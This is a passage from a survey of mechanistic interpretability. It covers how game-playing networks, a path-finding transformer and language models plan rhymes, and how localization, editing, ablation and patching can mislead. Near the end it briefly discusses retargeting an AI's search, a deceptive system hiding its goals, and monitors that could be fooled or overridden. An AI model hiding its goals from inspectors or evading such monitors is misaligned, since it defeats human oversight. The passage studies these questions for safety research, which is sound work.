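Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers has an effect of 79.9%, which lowers the probability of the ladder move to about 6%. The next most influential channel has an effect of 15.7%. The patch changes 1,805 of about 3.7 million activations, so the effect is highly concentrated. It is less clear how much of the mechanism this channel accounts for because, as a reader of Du's post pointed out, some components may push the other way, and the positive effects could then add up to more than 100%. Du did find late layers that lower the network's confidence in the ladder move when there is no breaker, so the other components could matter more than the remaining 20% suggests.

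The computation on either side of channel 118 is much more spread out. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help form the channel's signal, but together they reproduce only 31.5% of the effect on the ladder move. After the first five layers, many parts of the network pass the information on. When Du patched each channel across all layers, 152 of the 256 had an effect of at least 1%. Du decided that a full map of the computation would be too large to find in practice and would explain little.

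### Channels that seemed to play out the ladder

When Du plotted the activations of some channels, they looked like the ladder being played out, but those channels had no causal role in the network's judgement. A researcher who chose channels by eye, as Mini and colleagues did with the mouse, might have concluded that the network searches, but Du concluded that it uses simple heuristics.

Du's main reason is that the judgement is already present by layer 4. Information can travel at most two squares per layer, and the breaker in Du's example is far enough away to need at least four layers to affect the ladder move. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a procedure that extended the ladder by one square at each convolution might finish almost as quickly. The Sokoban network builds its routes in roughly this way.

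In another, more persuasive test, Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder. The network's choice of move changed completely, but channel 118 looked almost the same. If the channel represented the future moves of a ladder, it should have changed when the ladder disappeared. The channel seems to record whether a stone lies in a certain part of the board, and other parts of the network must determine whether that matters. Du did not find out how the network recognizes a ladder.

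Channel 118 also works for only one of the four directions a ladder can run. Two collaborators, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found similar early channels for the other three. Du used only two starting lengths because the network is much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders. One would expect this from rules of thumb fitted to common positions, though a step-by-step procedure with a limited range could also fail on long ladders.

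### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Researchers know the path-finding transformer's procedure in unusual detail. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a network with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input is a list of the 15 edges of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and it has to output the path from root to goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of all possible trees, it found the complete path in 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

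The input is a sequence of *tokens*, the units that a transformer processes. The network has a list of activations for each token, rather than for each square of a board, and attention heads can bring information to a token only from itself and earlier tokens. The network makes its prediction from the final token.

For each edge from A to B, the head in the first layer copies A to the position of B, which then holds the whole edge. A probe reading the edge from that position has an F1 score of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The same head also copies the goal to the final position.

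The heads in the following layers, which Brinkmann and colleagues call *deduction heads*, work backward from the goal. Each one finds the edge that leads into the node reached so far and copies the node at the other end. Suppose the correct path is R → A → B → C → G, where R is the root and G the goal.

| After layer | Path held at the final position |
|---|---|
| 1 | G |
| 2 | C → G |
| 3 | B → C → G |
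| 4 | A → B → C → G |
| 5 | R → A → B → C → G |

The network can now output A, the node that follows R. Five layers of deduction heads can climb at most five edges, but the path in this example has only four, so the head in layer 6 does not climb further.

To test this account, the team used *causal scrubbing*, a form of patching that replaces activations with others that should mean the same thing if the explanation is right. The account predicts, for example, that the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal. They therefore replaced its output with the output from a different tree that has the same node in that place. They scored the result as

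recovered performance = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (normal loss − random loss),

where loss measures prediction error and the random loss comes from guessing uniformly. If the normal loss were 0.1, the random loss 3.5 and the scrubbed loss 0.44, the score would be 3.06/3.4, or 90%. On paths of up to five edges, the real score was close to 100%. This is stronger evidence than damage from an ablation, because it tests what each head contributes as well as whether the head matters.

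### Spare tokens and a fallback for long paths

For paths with more than five edges, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time and stores the partial paths on tokens it no longer needs, such as commas or tokens whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these tokens *register tokens*. If the final position holds B → C → G and a register token holds A → E → B, the last layers can join the two paths at B.

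The registers come before the goal in the sequence, so they cannot depend on it. Each one usually starts from the same node, whatever the tree. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another if node 6 is a leaf (a node with no branches below it) or has not yet appeared in the list. After layer 4, a probe can read the partial paths with an F1 score of about 93%. Replacing the register activations has no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a substantial effect on longer paths.

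The heads in layers 5 and 6 also run a simple fallback rule that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. Every edge that does not start at the current node lowers the score of the node it leads to and raises the score of the node it comes from. For nodes with at most one child, if each change is one point, a leaf elsewhere in the tree ends at -1 and a node in the middle of a branch ends at 0. A child of the current node does not lose a point, so it ends at +1 if it has a child of its own and at 0 if it is a leaf. Nodes already on the path lose points separately. The rule often works on long paths, because a tree of only 16 nodes that contains a long path has few other branches.

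### A procedure that runs through the whole network

Although the procedure is known, it is not a separable component. Each layer performs one step with its own weights and passes the result to the next, so the procedure runs through the full depth of the network. Removing the head in layer 3 should break the chain of steps for all but the shortest paths. The same heads climb from the goal at one position and from other nodes at the registers, and the last two do different things depending on the length of the path. Extracting the path-finder would mean extracting nearly the whole network, but this network does nothing except find paths. A larger model with other tasks might use only a few heads per layer for the procedure, but it would still need several layers to take several steps.

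The procedure also doesn't compare alternatives, so in that sense it isn't search. Every node in a tree has at most one edge leading into it, so the climb from the goal never involves a choice. The registers do produce several partial paths, and the network keeps those that connect with the path from the goal. That resembles generating candidates and discarding some, but the network never ranks complete paths, since only one exists. On a graph with several routes to the goal, the network would have to choose between them, and training on trees doesn't require it to learn how.

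Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves toward the root, although the model was trained on lists in random order. Their early observations suggested that the model handles other orders with similar mechanisms but different registers. They also gave each node two different tokens, one for each end of an edge, which probably made the mechanism cleaner than it would be in ordinary text.

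### A rabbit at the end of the line

To complete a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. It could write the second line freely and look for a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write toward it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses the rhyme first.

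"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce a step of the model's computation instead of a layer's activations. In the main rhyming example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model has written any of the second.

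When the team suppressed those features and added one for "green", the final word changed only if they made the edit at the newline. The features also affect the words before the final one. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead the model to write that someone's hunger was "like" a starving rabbit. Suppressing "rabbit" changes the wording to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the newline made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

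The stored word shapes the phrases that lead up to it, so it is closer to a plan than to a record of which sound to match. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the transcoder had missed the features in the other half or the model had not planned. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because it is a closed model.

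### Present at the newline but rarely used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models: six sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, four of Gemma-3 from 1 to 27 billion, and four of Llama-3 from 1 to 70 billion. They used linear probes and activation patching instead of transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train.

Ma and Rui had another model write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model under study write its own. They then used probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at one token. In the larger models, a probe at the newline did much better than one at the first word of the second line, although the rhyme was about eight tokens away. The largest gap between the two grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest. As a control, they tried the same kind of probe on ordinary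 text. Eight tokens ahead, it did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

For the patching, they wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on one version, replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the other word. The table shows the results of replacing the activations in every layer at once.

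| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model clearly uses the information at the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, changing the last word worked in this model's early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Changing the newline began to work at about the same point, and its effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. They call this a handoff between the two tokens. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, the last word remained the effective place to patch in every layer.

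The probes find the rhyme at the newline in all three families, but that alone doesn't show that the models plan there. The newline token attends to the word before it, so it may pick up the rhyme without any later computation reading it from there. Patching could also miss a plan, since a model that kept the rhyme in both places might ignore a change to one of them. But in Qwen and Llama, changing only the last word still changes the rhyme even in late layers, long after the newline should have copied the original, so these models seem to make little or no use of the copy.

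The numbers come from only five pairs of lines. In layer 33 of the large Gemma model, the success rate for individual pairs ranges from 40% to 90%. For some of the Qwen models, the experiment cannot rule out an effect of up to about 20% at the newline. A separate test with many more lines still supports the overall pattern. Ma and Rui added a *steering vector*, the average difference between the activations for two rhymes. Adding it at the newline changed the rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of the large Gemma model and had no clear effect in the large Qwen and Llama models.

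### Five heads that carry a rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline in the large Gemma model. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each one attends from the newline to the last word of the first line. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time.

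That patch also copies in anything else the heads had picked up from the other line. To isolate the path from the last word, the researchers first ran the original line with only the last word's activations replaced, and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into a second, otherwise normal run. The five heads, two in layer 30 and three in layer 28, now changed the rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the rate achieved by replacing all the activations at the newline in the best layer. Random sets of heads and the feed-forward steps at the newline had no effect.

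Like the head in the chess network that carries information about a later move to the square of an earlier one, these heads move information that other parts of the network produce and use. Patching more heads weakened the result, to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen, so the set is not just part of a larger group of heads that contribute to the effect. Five pairs are too few to show whether every rhyme uses the same heads.

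These heads may also carry less than a plan. The model can read a requirement like "end with something that rhymes with *fear*" directly from the first line, whereas it has to choose a particular word, as in the "rabbit" example. Ma and Rui measured only whether the second line ended with the right sound, and did not test whether the large Gemma model settles on a word at the newline or writes toward it.

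### Writing toward the rhyme

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word (*forward planning*) and to produce words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). This excludes many cases where a probe merely predicts later text.

They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters, with transcoders. The models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that signal a line ending activate and direct attention back to the first line, where the model finds the sound to match. This agrees with Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen models keep reading the rhyme from the first line.

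Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. To test whether the altered line led up to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the altered and original lines, then steered the model toward the new rhyme in each. The model produced it about equally often in both, so the altered line had not made the new rhyme easier to reach. This suggests that the model does forward planning but little backward planning.

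The models did better over a distance of one word. When the next noun should be the word for someone who handles financial records, the largest model writes "an" because it has already represented "accountant". Setting the "accountant" features to zero makes "an" less likely. Multiplying such features by five makes it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get the article wrong. In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word also seem to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night".

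Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *What's the plan?*, where they study 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning as universal. They added a steering vector for a new rhyme at one token near the end of the first line, and most models then produced that rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme. When the token is the last word, however, this doesn't require a plan, because a model could use the altered sound at that token to choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line.

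Their test for backward planning is more informative. They took a finished couplet, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word again. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line was already leading to that rhyme. The topic could explain part of this. A first line that ends in "night" tends to produce a second line about the moon or the dark, which often ends in "light" whether or not the model was aiming for a rhyme. The two studies are compatible if open models of this size prepare for their rhymes a little, but too weakly for Hanna and Ameisen's test to detect.

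### Concentration without a board

Even when a task has no board, information about a network's later output can gather in a few places. A transformer has separate activations for each token whatever the task, so researchers can always check them position by position. The path-finding network collects its route at the final token and a few registers, and in the large Gemma model, five attention heads move information about the rhyme to the newline.

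Without a board, though, it is much harder to guess in advance where a model stores its plan. Jenner and colleagues could guess that the chess network would store a later move on one of that move's own squares. In a couplet, there is no similar reason to expect the planned rhyme at the newline rather than at the last word of the first line, and the Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters differ in which they use, even though they divide text into tokens in the same way. Ma and Rui do not know why. The place also changes within a single forward pass, so an edit at the last word redirects the larger Gemma model in an early layer but does little after layer 30.

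The located parts have also been shown to do only a narrow task. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose "an" before "accountant" and to complete a couplet, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. Ma and Rui tested the five heads only on couplets, so nobody knows whether the same heads help the model prepare for anything other than a rhyme.

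## From a located site to a part that can be inspected

The heads that carry a rhyme or the channels that track the cheese may not be parts that a person could read and rewrite, even though researchers have located them. Work on how language models recall facts gives reasons for caution, because researchers there have checked localization, editing and ablation against one another on hundreds of examples. The best-known warnings date from 2023, and later studies have confirmed some and revised others.

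### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a network kept a fact in one layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the words naming the subject, which destroys the answer, then restored the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

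tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about the Space Needle. The noise lowers that probability to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 50%.

The team then overwrote the facts with ROME, a method that slightly changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, and it achieved more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to overwrite at layer 6 (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

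The last comparison is partly a ceiling effect. When nearly every edit works, tracing has little variation left to explain, and the layer's large share probably comes mostly from the failures at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

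They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a site can influence the answer, but it may not be evidence of where the answer normally comes from. Wang and Veitch (2025) support this with a stricter test in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at each location and found a case where optimal edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. Sending the mouse to a false target is therefore weaker evidence about channel 55 than the patches that used natural activations from other mazes.

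Other recent results are more favourable to localization. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests knowledge editing in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one model, the layers that tracing ranked highest were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98), but this was much less true in another (0.33). These figures compare layers with one another, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact, so both results can hold.

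*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better than editing the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model. The edits took effect 95.2% of the time instead of 94.8%, and one measure of generalization rose from 70.9 to 75.0. But the last layers may be a weak baseline, since ROME did worst at the last layer of GPT-J.

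*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses localized edits to fix failures in language-model agents. On a Qwen model, changing only layers 24 to 31 beat the default edit in all three training runs without reducing general ability. The same approach failed on Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4 models. The researchers had written down two rules for predicting where it would work, and both made wrong predictions. One of the rules was based on how deep in the network the causal effect peaked. Localization can help with model editing, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

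### Parts that make up for one another

Ablation has the opposite problem, since it can make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measures two effects of each attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and let the later layers respond.

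On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm whatever depends on it. After the removal, a later attention layer contributed more, and late feed-forward steps that normally suppress the preferred answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

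An earlier explanation was that networks learn backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for them to form.

Later work has confirmed the effect in other models. GPT-2 Small has eight well-documented backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first tried to identify them by removing one head at a time, but this did little better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.60). Measuring how much more each head mattered once the three main heads were gone raised the area to 0.94. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found repair in GPT-2 XL, where the network recovered 0.97 logits after losing ten heads. It also found repair in a smaller model when the researchers compressed the weights of certain heads to 4 bits, so the effect is not limited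 to cases where components are switched off.

The explanation has changed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that the opposing heads are already active in the undamaged model, although the term "self-repair" suggests that the network responds to damage. Suppose that head A adds 3 to a logit and head B subtracts a third of whatever A adds. Together they contribute 2. If a researcher removes A, B has nothing to subtract, and the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. B follows the same rule before and after the removal, even though it seems to have compensated.

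Layers also oppose one another in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to the activations, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly undoes the one before it. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training and had appeared by 21%. The exceptions were Phi and GPT-2. GPT-2 does have backup heads, so this correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain all self-repair.

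A component is difficult to remove cleanly or describe on its own when another part of the network cancels some of its output. The output then overstates the component's final influence, and ablation understates what it supplies. This problem appeared in the Leela experiments, where cutting a second relay greatly increased the effect of cutting the first. In the mouse, losing channel 55 had only a slight effect, possibly because other channels also carry the cheese's position, because later layers offset the loss, or both.

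### Patches that open an unused route

Activation patching normally replaces a whole channel, head or layer. A researcher can also patch a single *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of activations, and leave the rest unchanged. This allows finer localization, because networks often spread one piece of information over many activations. However, it can also produce an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally.

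Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden activations, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

For an input of 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching h₃ from a run with an input of 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, because h₃ carries the input. Patching the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, from the same run, splits the difference of 4 in h₁ between the two. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in h₁, a *disconnected* activation that has no effect on the output, to switch on h₂, a *dormant* activation that is always zero in normal use.

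Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary", using information about which name came first. They trained one direction to carry this information in a feed-forward layer and another in the running total of activations just after it, and measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and a larger one means it has reversed on average.

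| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that site | −8% | 123.6% |

In the running total, all three patches have a similar effect, as expected if the direction carries information the model uses. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a part that cannot reach the output, and patching the complete layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The team found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers. They also show that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to a patch along one direction with a large disconnected part. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could overwrite facts in layers where tracing did not find them.

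Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their group had developed the method for training such directions. They calculate that in the toy network, the test for a disconnected part would also rule out h₃, which everyone accepts as genuine, because removing the disconnected part of h₃ leaves only 20% of its effect.

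That calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for a patch requires, preserves the full effect of h₃. But it also preserves the full effect of the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect that output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden activations makes the two directions swap roles.

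Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The patch in the feed-forward layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The preference for the right answer over the wrong one can fall by a large percentage even when the output barely changes. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right answer from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference has halved. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so shifting the preference by nearly half is a lot for one of them. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return the donor's answer.

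Both teams agree that the feed-forward layer normally carries hardly any of this information, which implies that a patch there can change the model's preference without revealing how the model usually forms it. Wu and colleagues found the information spread across attention heads instead. In the layer where it mainly appears, no single head flipped the answer, and the two most important heads together flipped it less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the whole attention step.

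More recent work supports the warning but limits its scope. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. These shifts can be harmless, or they can activate hidden pathways that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted such pathways in trained models and found that optimized interventions act through them when they are easier to use than the real mechanism. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the objective used to train a direction can inflate the direction's apparent effect.

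The game experiments least vulnerable to this problem are those that copied whole channels or squares from natural inputs. Edits along a probe's direction are more vulnerable, because a probe can predict a move from activations that do not cause it. One could test the Sokoban probes by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the next layer and checking whether the edit still redirects the agent.

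### What the grid contributes

Some of the neat localization in the game networks comes from their design. In a convolutional network, information about the cheese enters at the cheese's place on the grid and can spread only a short distance per layer, so a mark at that place is largely a result of the architecture. Leela's input has one token per square, so every activation belongs to a square, and the output computes each move from two of those squares.

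We can estimate how much the grid contributes by separating the choice of position from the choice of channel. The edit to channel 55 changed one of 32,768 activations (256 positions times 128 channels). Once the experimenter has picked a target, the position follows from the grid's layout. Training determined that this channel, one of 128, responds to cheese. Narrowing 32,768 activations down to one takes 15 successive halvings, and the grid accounts for eight of them.

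By the same reasoning, Leela deserves more credit. Its relay uses one attention weight out of about 1.5 million. One end of the relay is the first move's target square because the network is designed so that the output reads that square. The design does not require the other end to be the third move's target square, though that is a natural place for the information, since all information has to be stored on some square.

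Several controls can help, but they test different things. One is to compare the located components with random sets of the same size, as the studies of the mouse and the Sokoban agent do. This tests whether the located components matter more than others in the same network. The sets should also match in strength, because disturbing an influential component does more damage whatever it encodes. For a similar reason, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divides its measure of an edit's selectivity by the value for an edit to random components, so a ratio of 1 means the edit is no more selective than a random one. However, random channels lie on the same grid as the chosen ones, so this comparison cannot show what the grid contributes.

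An untrained copy of the network is a closer control because it has the same layout. If a probe does much better on the trained network, as with Leela, training must have made the information readable. But the comparison doesn't show that training would have concentrated the information if the architecture had provided other places to store it.

To find that out, researchers would have to train networks with and without a grid on the same game. For Sokoban, the network without a grid could be a transformer that receives a shuffled list of objects with their coordinates, plus some blank tokens that belong to no square. If information about its future pushes were still concentrated in a few tokens or directions, and editing them redirected the agent, the concentration would come from learning. If the plan were spread over the whole network, the tidy arrows on the board would be due much more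 to the convolutions. The two agents would need to play about equally well, or a difference in skill could explain the result.

The path-finding transformer offers partial evidence. It assembles the path at the final token because the output is read from there, but its use of commas and other spare tokens as registers is learned. The project page *Understanding Search in Transformers* describes an effort to find and retarget search in transformers trained on spatial tasks, which could supply more cases for comparison.

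### A proposal to retarget the search

The distinction between a site and a part matters for AI safety because of John Wentworth's 2022 proposal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a forum post subtitled "Just Retarget the Search", he argued that people with very good interpretability tools could skip most of the complicated schemes for making AI systems safe. They would find the system's search procedure and its internal concept of what people want, then make that concept the goal of the search.

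In programming terms, the proposal treats the network as if it contained a function

plan = search(goal, situation)

and replaces the first argument. For this to work, the search has to be general, so that it can make good plans for a goal it did not have in training. The goal also has to enter at a distinct place, or slot, that a person can overwrite. Finally, the new goal must be available in a format that the search accepts. A phrase such as "what the user intends" is no use unless the network has a corresponding concept and the search can take it as input.

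The Sokoban agent shows how a network could search without having a slot. Its preference for short routes is part of the search procedure, so it has no stored value for "short" that a person could replace with "long". Its targets are more like an argument to that procedure, since they come from the image and differ between levels, but they can only be squares to put boxes on.

Wentworth expects more general search because people seem to have it. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, lists the jobs of one forum administrator, who sets moderation policies, ships books in time for Christmas and runs weekly online events. He seems unlikely to have a separate planning mechanism for each. There is also an argument that such a search would have a slot for the goal, because a good way to solve a large problem is to break it into smaller ones, and a search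 that calls itself on each subproblem has to accept a new goal every time.

This argument gives stronger support for the claim that subgoals are replaceable than for the claim that final goals are. Someone who takes a job shipping books adopts a new subgoal but keeps the motives that led them to take the job. It is far from clear that someone with complete access to an adult's brain could find a single place to write in a new final goal. An editor could give a network with the same structure a new subgoal, but the network might stop pursuing it when it conflicted with the network's other goals.

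### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that selecting a plan is the important step. A system might choose the best of ten plans, or of a million, but most of the skill may lie in coming up with plans worth considering. The Sokoban network starts its routes at boxes and targets. If an experimenter changed the evaluation to favour a box in the far corner, the network would have no route to that corner to select. Similarly, the features that help a chess player find checkmates would do little to help it maximize the number of pawns on the board.

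The reply is that a general search would generate its shortcuts from the goal it receives. Many shortcuts also concern the environment, such as the fact that walls block boxes, and remain useful when the goal changes. This answers the objection only if the machinery that generates subgoals and shortcuts uses the goal from the same slot. If other preferences are built into that machinery, an editor would have to change those too, and most of the difficulty would be in changing them.

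*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) raises a different problem, which is how to know what to look for inside a transformer. A network that gradually narrows many possibilities to one is not necessarily searching. An image classifier discards irrelevant detail layer by layer until it settles on a label, but *Searching for Search* notes that this does not seem to be the kind of optimization people worry about. The chess network's preferences also change from layer to layer, and that may not be search either.

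*searching for searching for search* treats heuristics and search as ends of a spectrum, with heuristics accumulating into better approximations of search. On this view, an inspector can study how search-like a network is without a sharp definition of search. But the network's position on the spectrum determines whether retargeting it produces a competent agent, because an approximation that works for the goals in training may fail for the goal that an editor writes in.

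If shard theory is right, an agent may have several drives and no single goal to replace. Overwriting one drive would leave the others in place, and the agent might behave as intended only when the edited drive dominates. The mouse fits this description, with its separate pulls toward the cheese and the corner.

Defenders of retargeting answer that training should favour one search procedure with a simple objective, because it is a more compact way to do well at many tasks than a large collection of situational drives. Some add that this holds only if training covers a very wide range of tasks, since an agent trained on one task could manage with situational drives. The mouse is therefore weak evidence for either side, because its training was very narrow. The argument also depends on training favouring compact solutions, and Hubinger and colleagues had pointed to pressures against them.

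Even if the search and its slot exist, retargeting requires very accurate tools. An editor who misidentifies the slot, or finds only one of several, may get an agent with an unknown mixture of goals. A deceptive system might also obscure its goals. Other safety methods can use partial information. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one might point out that the other is representing something dangerous, which helps even if nobody understands the rest of the network.

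*Is Interpretability All We Need?* proposes a use of that kind: a warning light that turns on when a language model is simulating a villain. The light is no cause for concern if the user asked for a superhero comic, but if the user asked for help with a disarmament conference, the system discards the text and starts again. Such a detector needs to catch nearly every case but can tolerate some false alarms. It does not need to find a search procedure or a place to write a new goal.

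### What an inspector could do with each part

A goal slot would let an inspector see an agent's goal before its behaviour revealed it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent meant to seek doors. If its slot held "red" instead of "door", an inspector could catch the error while all the doors were still red. But the slot wouldn't show how the agent would pursue its goal, so an inspector who knows that the goal is the cheese can't tell whether the agent will break something on the way. Writing in a new goal also redirects the agent only if the rest of the network can pursue it.

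A plan store allows more specific warnings. Someone monitoring the Sokoban agent could raise an alarm when a planned push would trap a box, often many steps before the agent gets there. They would have to keep reading the plan because the agent revises it. Monitoring would also fail where a later stage overrides the stored plan, as the chess network's last layers sometimes do. Stopping the agent after an alarm is much easier than correcting the agent, because erasing the bad push leaves the process that produced it, and the network may write the push again.

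Finding where a network stores a value does not show how the network updates it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines models that track a changing state in two tasks, Q₈ and D₈. In both, editing one or two directions out of 3,584 changes the stored state and redirects the computation that follows. In Q₈, cutting a single attention connection removes 94% of the effect. In D₈, cutting any single component removes at most 24%, and a route of four connections accounts for 68.7%. An inspector could therefore read and overwrite the state through one or two directions in both tasks, but could cut the update at a single point only in Q₈.

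Knowing the full algorithm makes it possible to predict how a network will behave in untested situations. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to decide to strengthen the weights when routes faded on large boards. It also shows that the path-finding transformer can climb only a limited number of branches before it has to join partial paths or guess. For an agent with a wrong goal, it would show whether the goal sits in a slot that can be rewritten or is part of the procedure. The algorithm doesn't have to be separable for any of this, since a person can follow the path-finding transformer's procedure step by step even though it runs through nearly every layer.
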